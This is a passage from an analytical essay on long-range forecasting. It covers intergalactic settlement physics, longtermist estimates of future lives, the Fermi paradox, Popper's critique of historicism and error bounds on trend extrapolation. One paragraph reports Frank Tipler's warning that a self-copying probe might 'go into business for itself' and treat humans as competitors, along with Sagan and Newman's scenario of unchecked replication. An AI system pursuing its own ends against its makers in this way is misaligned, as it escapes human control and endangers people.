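where $m_1$ is the mass that arrives. They take the fusion exhaust speed to be 8.43% of the speed of light, close to the most that theory allows. A 30-gram replicator then needs a craft of nearly 14 tons, which they round up to 15. If the exhaust were a tenth slower, the craft would need 58 tons. At half the exhaust speed it would need about 6 million tons. The swarm could still power all the launches in under 300 years, but someone would have to build a gun that fires an object heavier than any ship at 80% of the speed of light.

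Dust matters because at 99% of the speed of light a grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram hits with roughly the energy of a grenade. The number of craft needed for one to arrive is $e^{dA\rho}$, where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the craft's cross-section and $\rho$ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, it would be 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions of craft per galaxy. They conclude that travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster that contains the Milky Way and Andromeda, would then become problematic. Slower craft would do better under the same formula, needing at most about a thousand per galaxy instead of two. Either way, Andromeda stays within reach, so this weakness threatens their larger conclusion more than claim A.

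The inputs have very different kinds of support.

| Input | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The Sun's output; the energy needed to reach a given speed | Measurement and well-tested law |
| The expansion of the universe | Measurement, extended billions of years ahead |
| Dust between galaxies | A measured upper limit, plus a model of grain sizes |
| A 30-gram replicator | Engineering assumption, by analogy with seeds |
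| Machines that dismantle a planet unaided | Engineering assumption |
| Efficiency of mirrors, launchers and rockets | Engineering assumption |
| A craft that still works on arrival | Engineering assumption |
| Somebody wants to do it and pays | Guess about motives |

Physics determines how much energy a launch needs, but whether the craft can be built depends on engineering assumptions, and experts disagree about the most important one, the feasibility of self-copying machines. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats self-copying probes as feasible and refers doubters to a 2022 article whose title calls them "imminent". *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) puts a fully robotic self-copying factory beyond current technology and suggests that perhaps only a civilization that already had a Dyson sphere would build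 one. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the self-copying machines must come first, because they build the Dyson swarm. The 2021 paper offers a way around this problem, a factory guided by astronauts, which would cost $500 billion or more.

The endurance of the spacecraft deserves more attention than it gets. Armstrong and Sandberg treat a trip to another galaxy as a longer version of a trip to another star, provided the cargo can stay inert. The spacecraft would have to restart after three million years and land itself, and nobody has kept a complex machine working for even a thousand years.

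They argue that expansion doesn't require a whole civilization to want it. One religious group, band of space enthusiasts or persecuted minority might be enough, and a government might send craft first to stop such groups from escaping. This is a good reply to the claim that advanced societies would lose interest, but it assumes that a small group will be able to afford expansion and that nobody could stop it.

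### From galaxies to future lives

Estimates of how many people will ever live also use calculations like this one. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They support this with six scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). Scenarios labelled "digital" count conscious computer programs as lives.

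| Scenario | Future lives | Centuries | Lives per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^4 | 10^10 |
| Earth, digital | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^14 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^30 | 10^7 | 10^23 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^11 | 10^25 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^45 | 10^11 | 10^34 |

Each total is a duration multiplied by a density of lives. For the Solar System, Newberry starts from about 10 billion people on Earth and notes that the Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that reaches Earth. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^19 lives per century. This assumes that people will use all the sunlight, that each person will need as much of it as people do now, and that settlement will reach capacity so early that the period of growth can be ignored. For the Milky Way, Newberry multiplies again by the number of stars, which treats every star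 as if it were like the Sun.

Multiplying an average duration by an average density also assumes that the two are unrelated. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, a civilization has 10^10 people per century and lasts 10^8 centuries. In the other, it fills the Solar System with 10^19 people per century but destroys itself after 10^4 centuries. The true average is 5 × 10^22 lives, but multiplying the two averages gives 2.5 × 10^26, 5,000 times too many.

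The published figures also contain mistakes. Newberry's text gives 10^35 lives for the Milky Way, but the table gives 10^36. Newberry also reports 10^28 expected lives for an "extremely conservative reader" who sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of expansion into the Solar System, rules out anything larger and expects almost no digital people. Multiplying the stated inputs gives about 10^23. Neither mistake would matter to Greaves and MacAskill, whose main estimate is 10^24 and who think any reasonable figure is at least that.

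They explain that the estimates are so high because the scenarios differ by many powers of ten. The largest scenario that someone gives any real chance then accounts for almost all of the average. A 0.01% chance of a Milky Way full of biological people adds 10^32 lives to the average, while certainty of the Earth scenario would add 10^14. They cite Armstrong and Sandberg's paper as evidence that space settlement is feasible. Most of the expected population therefore comes from a claim that settlement is possible, combined with a small probability that nobody has measured.

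The choice affects what they recommend. They estimate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives in the near future. On their main estimate, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids adds 300,000 future lives on average, but on the Earth-only estimate of 10^14 future lives, it adds 0.00003. The Earth-only estimate is easier to defend, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* also gets 10^14, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion lives per century.

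### Reasons people might not go

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, set out the practical obstacles to settling space in *A City on Mars* (2023). Nobody has spent much more than 14 months in space at a stretch, and nobody knows whether pregnancy or childhood in Martian gravity would go well. The Weinersmiths doubt that Mars has anything worth the cost of shipping home. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to claim territory there but leaves the rights to mined material in dispute, so a scramble for the few good sites could start a conflict. The Weinersmiths recommend waiting until biologists and lawyers have done much more work.

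The biological objections hardly apply to a 30-gram probe, because it carries no people. They are serious objections to the scenarios that fill the Solar System with biological people, although Newberry prefers artificial habitats to planets, and engineers could spin the habitats to simulate gravity. The legal objection does apply to Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, because a country that dismantled Mercury would find it hard to deny that it had claimed the planet.

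The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further in *Dark Skies* (2020), arguing that large-scale expansion would make humanity less safe. A technique that steers an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one toward it, and settlements on different worlds could become rivals with terrible weapons and no shared government. Armstrong and Sandberg, by contrast, think spreading out protects a civilization from natural disasters and its own wars. Deudney's argument seems stronger for the next few centuries, when settlements would be close enough to attack one another and too dependent on Earth to survive its loss. Armstrong and Sandberg's argument is stronger later, when settlements are farther apart. But if the early period is as dangerous as Deudney believes, fewer civilizations survive it, and claim A becomes less likely.

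*Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* reports the physicist Frank Tipler's warning that a self-copying probe clever enough to do its job might "go into business for itself" and treat humans as competitors. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman calculated that a single probe, multiplying without limit, could turn the whole Galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they concluded that any species able to build such a probe would see the danger and decide not to build it.

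### Timetables for the Moon and Mars

A civilization that can go somewhere may not go, as the United States showed after the first Moon landing. In September 1969 the Space Task Group, a committee led by Vice President Spiro Agnew, gave President Richard Nixon its plan, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969). It concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years, with a first expedition leaving as early as 1981. Under the plan, a station orbiting the Moon, followed by a base on its surface, could come in the second half of the 1970s.

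None of this happened. According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, the most ambitious option required more than doubling the agency's budget by 1980, and Nixon thought the plans too grandiose and far too expensive. The last Apollo crew landed in 1972. Of the main proposals, Nixon approved only the space shuttle, which first flew in 1981, two years late.

The committee's 1981 date applied only if the country accepted the commitment. The country didn't, so nobody learned whether the engineers were right. But readers who took 1981 as a forecast had reason to doubt it at the time. The Space Task Group itself recorded that NASA's yearly spending had already fallen from almost $6 billion to about $4 billion, and its workforce from 420,000 to about 190,000.

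As of late 2026, no one has landed on the Moon since 1972. Lada (2026), in *When will NASA launch Artemis III*, reports that Artemis II launched on 1 April and took four astronauts around the Moon. The next mission, Artemis III, was supposed to land there, but in February NASA changed it to a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV, according to Wattles (2026), in *NASA abruptly adds a new step to its path to moon landing*. In October NASA (2026) confirmed 2027 for the test and 2028 for the landing. According to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026), outside experts doubt the 2028 date, and China aims to land astronauts by 2030.

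Missions to Mars are further off. SpaceX had planned to send five uncrewed Starship rockets there at the end of 2026 but postponed the flights to work on the Moon lander, according to Sega's *НАСА притисна Илон Мъск да избере Луната пред Марс* (2026), a Bulgarian account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Jones writes in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) that Starship has reached orbit but still has to demonstrate major capabilities before full missions to the Moon or Mars. These delays matter a good deal when judging any dated claim about space settlement, but very little when judging claim A, which has no date.

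### The silent sky as a test

If civilizations can cross between galaxies, others may have had time to reach us, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where they all were. Armstrong and Sandberg sharpen it by calculating how many galaxies a civilization could have reached us from. A civilization that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. For one that left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number rises to 388 million.

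This gives us a way to test claim A without waiting for a launch. One explanation of the silence is that some limit on machines or materials stops every civilization from making the trip, and such a limit would stop ours too. Claim A remains possible under the other explanations, which are that civilizations are extremely rare, die early, stay at home, or hide. Armstrong and Sandberg think hiding would be fairly easy. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that civilizations cannot keep up exponential growth. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) takes intergalactic settlement to be feasible and infers that civilizations must be very rare, unless rebuilding living beings from digital data is physically impossible.

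How strongly the silence counts against claim A depends on how likely silence would be if the trip were possible. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the trip is possible. If a possible trip would still leave a 50% chance of silence, because nobody else exists or nobody comes, then the silence lowers the reader's probability to 33%. If it would leave only a 1% chance of silence, the reader's probability drops to about 1%.

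*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that it should not surprise us much that we see no sign of other civilizations. People usually multiply single best guesses for the chance that a star has planets, that life begins on one, and so on, and get a large number of civilizations. But scientists are uncertain about some of these chances by many powers of ten, so the average number of civilizations can be large even if there is a good chance that there are no others. Suppose the chance that a given star produces a civilization is equally likely to be 1 in 10^9 or 1 in 10^25. With 2.5 × 10^11 stars in the Milky Way, the average is 125 civilizations. Yet there is a 50% chance that the smaller figure is correct, in which case we are almost certainly alone, even among those 388 million galaxies.

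The rarity of civilizations is a convincing explanation of the paradox, because nobody knows how easily life begins. But if civilizations are rare, a silent sky is roughly what we should expect whether or not anyone can travel between galaxies, so the silence is a weaker test of whether such travel is possible. Future discoveries could make the test stronger. If astronomers found the remains of several technological civilizations near us, none of which had spread, rarity would no longer explain the silence, and people would have much better reason to doubt that our civilization will ever reach Andromeda.

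## Ask whether the forecast depends on knowledge nobody has yet

Sending a craft to Andromeda would require machines that copy themselves and a craft that still works after three million years, and nobody knows how to build either. Superintelligence may also require ideas that nobody has had. Karl Popper thought that depending on future knowledge ruins a forecast. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he said he had proved, on strictly logical grounds, that nobody can predict the future course of history.

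Popper used "historicism" to mean the view that social science should predict history by finding its laws or trends. His main target was Marxism, which had attracted him when he was young. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani quotes an interview in which Popper called the doctrine a trap. According to the doctrine, if science shows that socialism must come, people who resist it only add to the deaths along the way, so everyone has a duty to help bring it about.

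### Popper's five steps

Popper's argument runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can do for society what theoretical physics does for nature.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

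Few people would dispute the first step, and the last three follow fairly easily if the second is true. Popper defended the second step briefly, saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, the idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

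Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. Under this argument, economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

### Why a predictor cannot get ahead of itself

Popper admitted that his short defense was not a proof. He published the full proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. The proof's conclusion is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

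As a rough sketch of the argument, suppose that at 11:00 a computer starts to predict its own exact state at noon. That state depends on everything the computer does in the meantime, including the work of predicting. A complete prediction therefore has to describe all of that work, and writing the description takes time too, so the computer cannot finish before noon.

Turing had already proved a related result about the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a computer program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a test program that could always tell correctly, for any other program. A programmer could then write a second program that runs this test on itself, then runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop, and stops if the test predicts that it will run forever. The test is wrong either way, so no test can be right about every program.

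Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* gives a physical version, borrowed from the philosopher Richard Holton. A supercomputer knows every law of physics and every detail of a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59 it must press a button if it predicts that the blue bulb will light at noon, and leave the button alone if it predicts red. A simple circuit detects whether the button was pressed and lights the bulb that the supercomputer did not predict. The supercomputer is bound to be wrong, even in a universe where earlier causes fix every event.

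Philosophers disagree about how much this shows. Rummens and Cuypers argued in 2010 that the prediction fails because it is revealed, and that a computer that kept its answer secret could be right. Victor Gijsbers replied in 2023 that the problem is the one Turing found, and that even an observer outside the universe would fail if the box could carry out the same calculation. Takács sides with Gijsbers and adds the case of a man who reads a correct prediction of his own decision on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so the prediction may no longer be correct. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes the more modest claim that nobody can predict something while also acting to disprove the prediction.

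For judging forecasts, this dispute matters less than the standard all these arguments use, which is that the predictor must be exactly right, or right in every case. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books*, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future *with certainty*. Forecasters who give probabilities claim much less than that.

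Computers often make partial predictions about themselves. If a computer has copied 400 of 1,000 files in four minutes, it can estimate that the rest will take about six more. The estimate may be wrong, but it is often useful because the computer has a count of the files left, and copying them is similar to the work already done. A computer searching for a mathematical proof can't make the same estimate without information about how long the proof is or whether one exists. AI research resembles the copying in some respects and the search in others, and much of the disagreement over claim B is about which resemblance matters more.

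### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version of Popper's argument in a passage from *After Virtue* that Masrani quotes. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then stops, because describing the wheel amounts to inventing it, so nobody is going to invent it later. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, because the prediction has to contain the concept.

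This is convincing about the content of a discovery. But the same person could have predicted that within ten years two people would be able to move a load that now takes ten. That forecast specifies a problem and a date but not the solution, and the tribe could check it ten years later. Similarly, a physicist can predict that somebody will unify quantum mechanics and general relativity by 2100 without knowing what the theory will be. Claim B is this kind of forecast, because it specifies what a machine will be able to do but not how it will work.

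MacIntyre could answer that the forecast about the load makes sense but has no basis, because nobody who lacks the idea of the wheel can know how hard it is to think of. This is a better objection, and the answer depends on whether the forecaster has a record of similar problems. Suppose mathematicians keep a list of 200 open problems, and each has a 5% chance of being solved in the next year, independently of the others. A forecaster who knows none of the solutions can still expect ten to be found, with about a 97% chance that the number will be between 4 and 16.

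The method is much weaker for a single problem, which may be unlike the rest of the list. Still, people can have reasons for a view about that problem before anyone solves it. For example, mathematicians who have proved several special cases may have grounds to think that a general proof is near.

### Which parts of claims A and B depend on new knowledge

Popper's argument hardly affects the claim that intergalactic travel is physically possible, because that claim depends on physics people already know. New physics might overturn it, but that is true of any scientific claim. The attainment claim, that a civilization from Earth will one day be able to make the trip, does depend on future knowledge. The logical objection doesn't apply to it because the claim leaves out what the missing inventions are and when they will come, but this also makes the claim less precise.

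Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, illustrate the difference between truth and precision with a classroom trick. One of them promised to cancel a class's homework if he failed to predict a hundred coin flips in a row, then predicted each time that the coin would land on either heads or tails. Claim A is more informative because it could turn out false, but leaving out the date likewise makes it less likely to be wrong.

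Predictions about what a civilization will do once it can travel between galaxies are harder to defend. Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will saturate the universe depends on what our descendants will know and want over millions of years. They may discover a better use for their energy than settling galaxies, or a reason not to go, and we can't describe that discovery now.

For claim B, the main question is whether present methods are enough. If superintelligence needs only more computing power and steady improvement of known techniques, most of the necessary knowledge already exists, and the forecast is largely about money, chips and time. If it needs a new concept as unfamiliar as the wheel once was, no forecaster can work out the date by reasoning about that concept.

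A reader can estimate the two cases separately. Suppose there is a 40% chance that present methods are enough, a 70% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2035 if they are, and a 10% chance if they aren't. The probability of claim B is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%. Popper's argument is mainly an objection to the 10%. If the reader has no idea what that number should be and allows anything from 0 to 50%, the probability of claim B ranges from 28% to 58%. The missing knowledge makes the forecast less exact, but it doesn't reduce the probability to zero.

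The difficulty of predicting discoveries also makes confident skepticism harder to justify. Someone who is sure that the necessary ideas will not arrive before 2036 is also predicting the growth of knowledge. Masrani calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). If the reason is that nobody can predict discoveries, then predicting that we will not have AGI in that time has the same problem.

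Popper's argument is strongest against detailed accounts of what happens after superintelligence arrives. A superintelligent machine would presumably have ideas no human has had. A forecaster can list problems it might solve, such as particular diseases. But a detailed forecast of the following century would have to include the machine's discoveries, and anyone who could describe those would already have made them.

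### Trends mistaken for laws

Popper's second charge against historicism doesn't depend on new knowledge. He thought historicists confused trends with laws.

A law holds wherever its conditions are met. In an example from *The Poverty of Historicism*, the law is that every thread of a certain kind breaks when it carries more than one pound. If we also know that someone has hung two pounds on such a thread, we can deduce that it will break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper regarded conditional predictions like this ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") as typical of science. Scientists can also make unconditional predictions, such as when eclipses will occur, but only if they also know that the laws' conditions will be met. Popper thought this works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, as the solar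 system nearly is and human society is not.

A trend is only a record of what has happened in one place over one period. Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about, but he insisted that they last only as long as the conditions behind them. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces his example from Marx, who saw a trend toward the accumulation of "means of production", such as factories and machines. Popper argued that this trend would be unlikely to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought historicists believed in "absolute trends" that would continue whatever the conditions, because they could not imagine the conditions changing.

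A useful lesson from this criticism is that forecasters should try to imagine what would make the trend stop. Progress in AI currently depends on growing supplies of chips and electricity, on investors who keep paying for them, and on governments that allow the work to continue. A forecaster who lists such conditions, and gives a different forecast for the case where one fails, has done what Popper asked. How far off the forecast might be even if the conditions hold is a separate, statistical question.

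Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* brought Popper's charge against Kurzweil and similar writers in 2017. Perone accepted their making predictions but objected to their presenting them as science. The charge fits Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which extrapolates from a trend in microchips to the destiny of the universe, but it doesn't fit every forecast about AI. Lifland and colleagues state that their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Bostrom's completion conjecture applies only if development does not effectively cease. Those conditions are incomplete, but they make the forecasts conditional in the way Popper allowed.

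### Are climate forecasts different?

If Popper's arguments ruled out every forecast that depends on future knowledge and behavior, they would seem to rule out forecasts of the climate in 2100 too. Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, raised this objection when Masrani used Popper against longtermism, which Greaves and MacAskill defend.

Daniel pointed out that planning for climate change also involves social and technological developments that nobody can predict in Popper's sense. These include the progress of batteries, carbon capture and nuclear fusion. We do not conclude that climate policy is pointless. Daniel therefore thought that forecasting dangerous AI was harder than forecasting the climate but not a different *kind* of problem. Forecasters in both fields can extend trends conditionally. They can calculate when the Earth would become uninhabitable if current data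 continued, or what computing power equal to a brain's would cost if Moore's law continued. (Moore's law is the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years.)

Masrani replied that climate forecasts and superintelligence forecasts do differ in kind. Climate scientists use laws, such as the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which implies that warmer air can hold more water vapor. Forecasters of superintelligence have only trends, and trends stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

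A simplified climate calculation shows what each of them gets right. To a good approximation, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide is

$$\Delta T = S \log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right),$$

where $C$ is the concentration of carbon dioxide, $C_0$ is its level before industrialization, about 280 parts per million, and $S$ is the warming from each doubling. Suppose $S$ is somewhere between 2.5 and 4°C, a range that climate scientists consider likely.

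| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Warming if S = 2.5°C | Warming if S = 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1.7°C | 2.7°C |
| 900 | 4.2°C | 6.7°C |

The formula and the range for $S$ come from physics and observation. Which row applies depends on how much fossil fuel people will burn, and that depends on politics and on inventions nobody has made yet. We can't predict that from physics alone, so climate scientists publish projections for several assumed paths of emissions. These are conditional forecasts of the sort Popper accepted.

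So Daniel is right that an *unconditional* forecast of the temperature in 2100 has much the same weakness as a forecast of superintelligence. But Masrani is right about the step from the assumption to the result. Climate scientists can use tested physics to calculate a range for the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide, while AI forecasters have no comparable law for working out whether a given amount of computing power will be enough for superintelligence. Daniel's example about the price of a brain's worth of computing stops before that step, because a company that bought the computing power would still need to know how to make it think. AI researchers have measured regular relations between computing power and performance, some of which they call scaling laws, but nobody has derived from them the point at which a machine becomes much better than the best humans.

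That is a difference in kind, though it concerns only one step of the forecast. It might disappear if researchers developed a well-tested theory of how abilities depend on computing power and training.

Masrani also overstates the contrast in other ways. He attributes successful climate prediction to physical laws, but then cites the statistician Nate Silver to argue that detailed climate forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead are close to meaningless. Silver reports a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought their models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. The survey is old, but if Masrani accepts it, physical laws were not enough to make those forecasts reliable. The greenhouse effect supports the general conclusion that more carbon dioxide means more warming much better than it supports a sea-level figure for a particular decade.

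Masrani, like Popper, also holds that evidence can only show which theories are wrong. But *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies throughout on inductive inference, treating evidence as positive support for its conclusions. It would be inconsistent to hold up climate science as the model for forecasters and then forbid forecasters to reason inductively.

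The two also disagree about *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, books that warned of famine and collapse. Daniel cited them as the result of planning only around the parts of the future that seem well defined. Masrani replied that the books treated trends as laws. His explanation seems better for the famines forecast for the 1970s, since critics traced that failure to an assumption that population would keep growing while technology and society stayed the same. It is less fair to *The Limits to Growth*. As Masrani quotes it, *The Limits to Growth* said the limits would become evident by 2072 *if* growth trends did not change, and added that people could change them. This forecast is conditional, and its date is still 46 years away.

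### Laws need conditions too

Masrani argues that laws can support long-range prediction because they hold everywhere and always. Popper also required the system to be isolated and stable. According to Maynard Smith's review, he had a further reason for caution, because the mathematician Jacques Hadamard had shown that tiny differences in starting conditions can lead to huge differences later, even when laws determine every step. Nobody can measure the starting conditions perfectly, so knowing the laws may not be enough for long-range prediction.

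Another problem, Ćirković and Walker argue, is that the universe will become less predictable as technology gives intelligent beings the power to interfere with more of it. In 1945 astronomers forecast the return of Halley's Comet in 1986, and they now expect it to be closest to the Sun on 28 July 2061. Astronomers have better instruments and methods than in 1945, yet Ćirković and Walker think we should be less confident in the 2061 forecast than in the earlier one. By 2061 more governments and companies may be able to push the comet off course, and somebody might want to. The chance of this is small, but larger than it was in 1986.

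If claim A is true, astronomers' forecasts for the distant future also depend on what people will know and want. As an example of a forecast that laws make possible, Masrani cites the prediction that two moons of Uranus, Desdemona and Cressida, will collide in about a million years. A civilization that can take Mercury apart could probably prevent that collision, or use both moons for raw material first. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation avoids most of this difficulty because it estimates what a civilization *could* do with the Sun's energy, which doesn't require predicting what the civilization will choose.

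### Critics of Popper's argument

Sandberg replied to Popper in *Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg, 2021), a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society. He argued that Popper's critique goes too far, and discussed which kinds of prediction are possible and how to study the long-range future through falsifiable claims. His work with Armstrong fits this approach. Without waiting for a launch, an astronomer could undermine their conclusion about distant galaxies by finding far more dust between galaxies than they assumed.

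Other critics have questioned whom Popper refuted. In *Historical Laws*, a reviewer of his book often could not tell who had ever held the theory Popper was refuting. The philosopher Richard McDonough thinks the argument refutes Marx, who claimed to have a scientific theory of historical development. In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, he argues that it does not refute Oswald Spengler, who wrote about the rise and decline of whole cultures, because Spengler's theory was of a different type. This distinction does little to help anyone who wants to call claim B scientific, since the argument applies best to people who claim to have a science of the future.

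Popper's argument also relies on a modest forecast. His first premise is about the past and present, so his conclusion about the future follows only if knowledge keeps growing and shaping history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as extremely likely in view of the evidence, which is a reasonable inference from a trend. A defender of Popper can reply that the possibility of important new knowledge is enough to show that nobody can predict history with certainty. But this defense does not rule out forecasts that say only that something is probable.

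*An Apologia for Theoretical History* (1997) offers the most useful criticism of Popper's attack. It accepts that the attack remains formidable but argues that Popper misunderstood how natural scientists work and set too strict a standard for social science. Historians can look for regularities of limited scope and find the boundaries within which each one holds, rather than choosing between one universal law and no laws at all.

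The historian Peter Turchin takes a similar approach. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests their predictions against historical data to learn which models are right. He distinguishes this from prophecy, by which he means an unconditional statement of what will happen. Someone forecasting AI progress can do the same, for example by fitting a model to results up to 2023 and checking it against results from 2024 to 2026. A good match would give some evidence about the range of systems and tasks over which the trend holds, without making it a law, and a bad match would show where it stops.

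## Extrapolate a measured trend and state its error

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded the chipmaker Intel, put the doubling time in Moore's law at one year, and in 1975 he changed it to two. Over 20 years, that revision reduces the projected growth from a factor of about a million to a factor of about a thousand.

To fit an exponential trend, a forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each measurement. If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, the logarithms lie on a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Suppose some measure of computer performance rises from 1 to 148 in ten years. Its logarithm rises from 0 to 5, or 0.5 a year, which means growth of 65% a year and a doubling every 1.4 years. To project the trend *t* years ahead, the forecaster multiplies the last measurement by $e^{0.5t}$. Performance would be 12 times as high after five years and 3.3 million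 times as high after thirty.

### Kurzweil's law and Modis's objection

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, compared 49 calculators and computers by how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, so the growth rate was increasing. Moore's law covered only the most recent part of this trend. Kurzweil expected chipmakers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 and another method to take over, as chips had taken over from earlier machines.

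He then applied the idea to technological progress as a whole, whose pace he thought was doubling every decade. If the first decade of the century brought 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, the second brought 40, and so on, the whole century would bring 20,460 years' worth, close to Kurzweil's figure of 20,000. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has a unit for progress as a whole. Its pace depends on which events someone decides to count, unlike the speed and price of the 49 machines, which anyone can look up.

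In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil counted milestones such as the first cells, agriculture and the Internet, and showed that the gaps between them shrink toward the present. The data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, who objected to how Kurzweil used them. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis explained that one of his lists consisted of his own guesses and that another had come without dates, which he filled in. Both lists relied heavily on the other twelve. Kurzweil added a list that was the average of thirteen others and presented all 15 as independent sources.

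None of this proves that anyone picked the milestones to fit the curve, but a biased selection could produce it unintentionally. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) pointed out that people remember recent events best, so a list of important events will cluster near the present. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the Internet, and he wondered whether people would have heard of either in a thousand years. The curve also failed as a forecast. The exponential that Modis fitted to the milestones predicted the next five between 2009 and 2021 and an infinite amount of change by 2023.

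Modis thought that Kurzweil had chosen the wrong kind of curve. Growth toward a ceiling $M$ often follows an S-curve, also called a logistic curve,

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)}},$$

where $a$ sets the steepness and $t_0$ is the midpoint. It looks exponential at first and flattens later. Early on, the two are almost impossible to tell apart. When the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% too high, and ordinary noise in the data can hide a difference of that size.

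In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson chip of that year had 3.1 billion, which puts his ceiling below 25 billion. Apple's M2 Max, released in 2023, has 67 billion. Modis was right that exponential growth ends, but he had no reliable way to predict when.

### How large the error should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far projections of this kind go wrong. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

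$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which they estimated from the first and last points alone, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $s$. Each shock moves the starting point for every later year, so the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the data and treats each year's deviation as temporary will understate the error.

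With $m$ years of data, the variance of the error $t$ years ahead is about

$$s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

The $t$ term comes from new shocks, and the $t^2/m$ term comes from misjudging the growth rate. The second term matters more at long range, because a small error in the growth rate puts the forecast further off every year.

In the example above, log growth is 0.5 a year and there are ten years of data. If $s$ is 0.15, the variance after five years is 0.0225 × 7.5, or 0.17. Its square root is 0.41, so the typical error is a factor of $e^{0.41}$, or 1.5. After 30 years the variance is 0.0225 × 120, or 2.7, and the typical error is a factor of about 5. At the trend rate, performance grows by a factor of 5 in 1.64/0.5 years, or a little over three. A forecast of how powerful computers will be in 30 years can therefore be wrong by a factor of 5 while the forecast date for reaching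 a given power is wrong by only about three years.

A noise level of 0.15 is optimistic for something that grows this fast. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of transistors fell by 0.50 a year with an $s$ of 0.24, and faster improvement generally came with more noise. Squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years. Their fuller formula allows for this correlation between years and for uncertainty in $s$.

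| Assumptions (growth 0.5 a year, 10 years of data) | Typical error after 5 years | Typical error after 30 years | The 30-year error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.15, simple formula | factor of 1.5 | factor of 5 | 3 |
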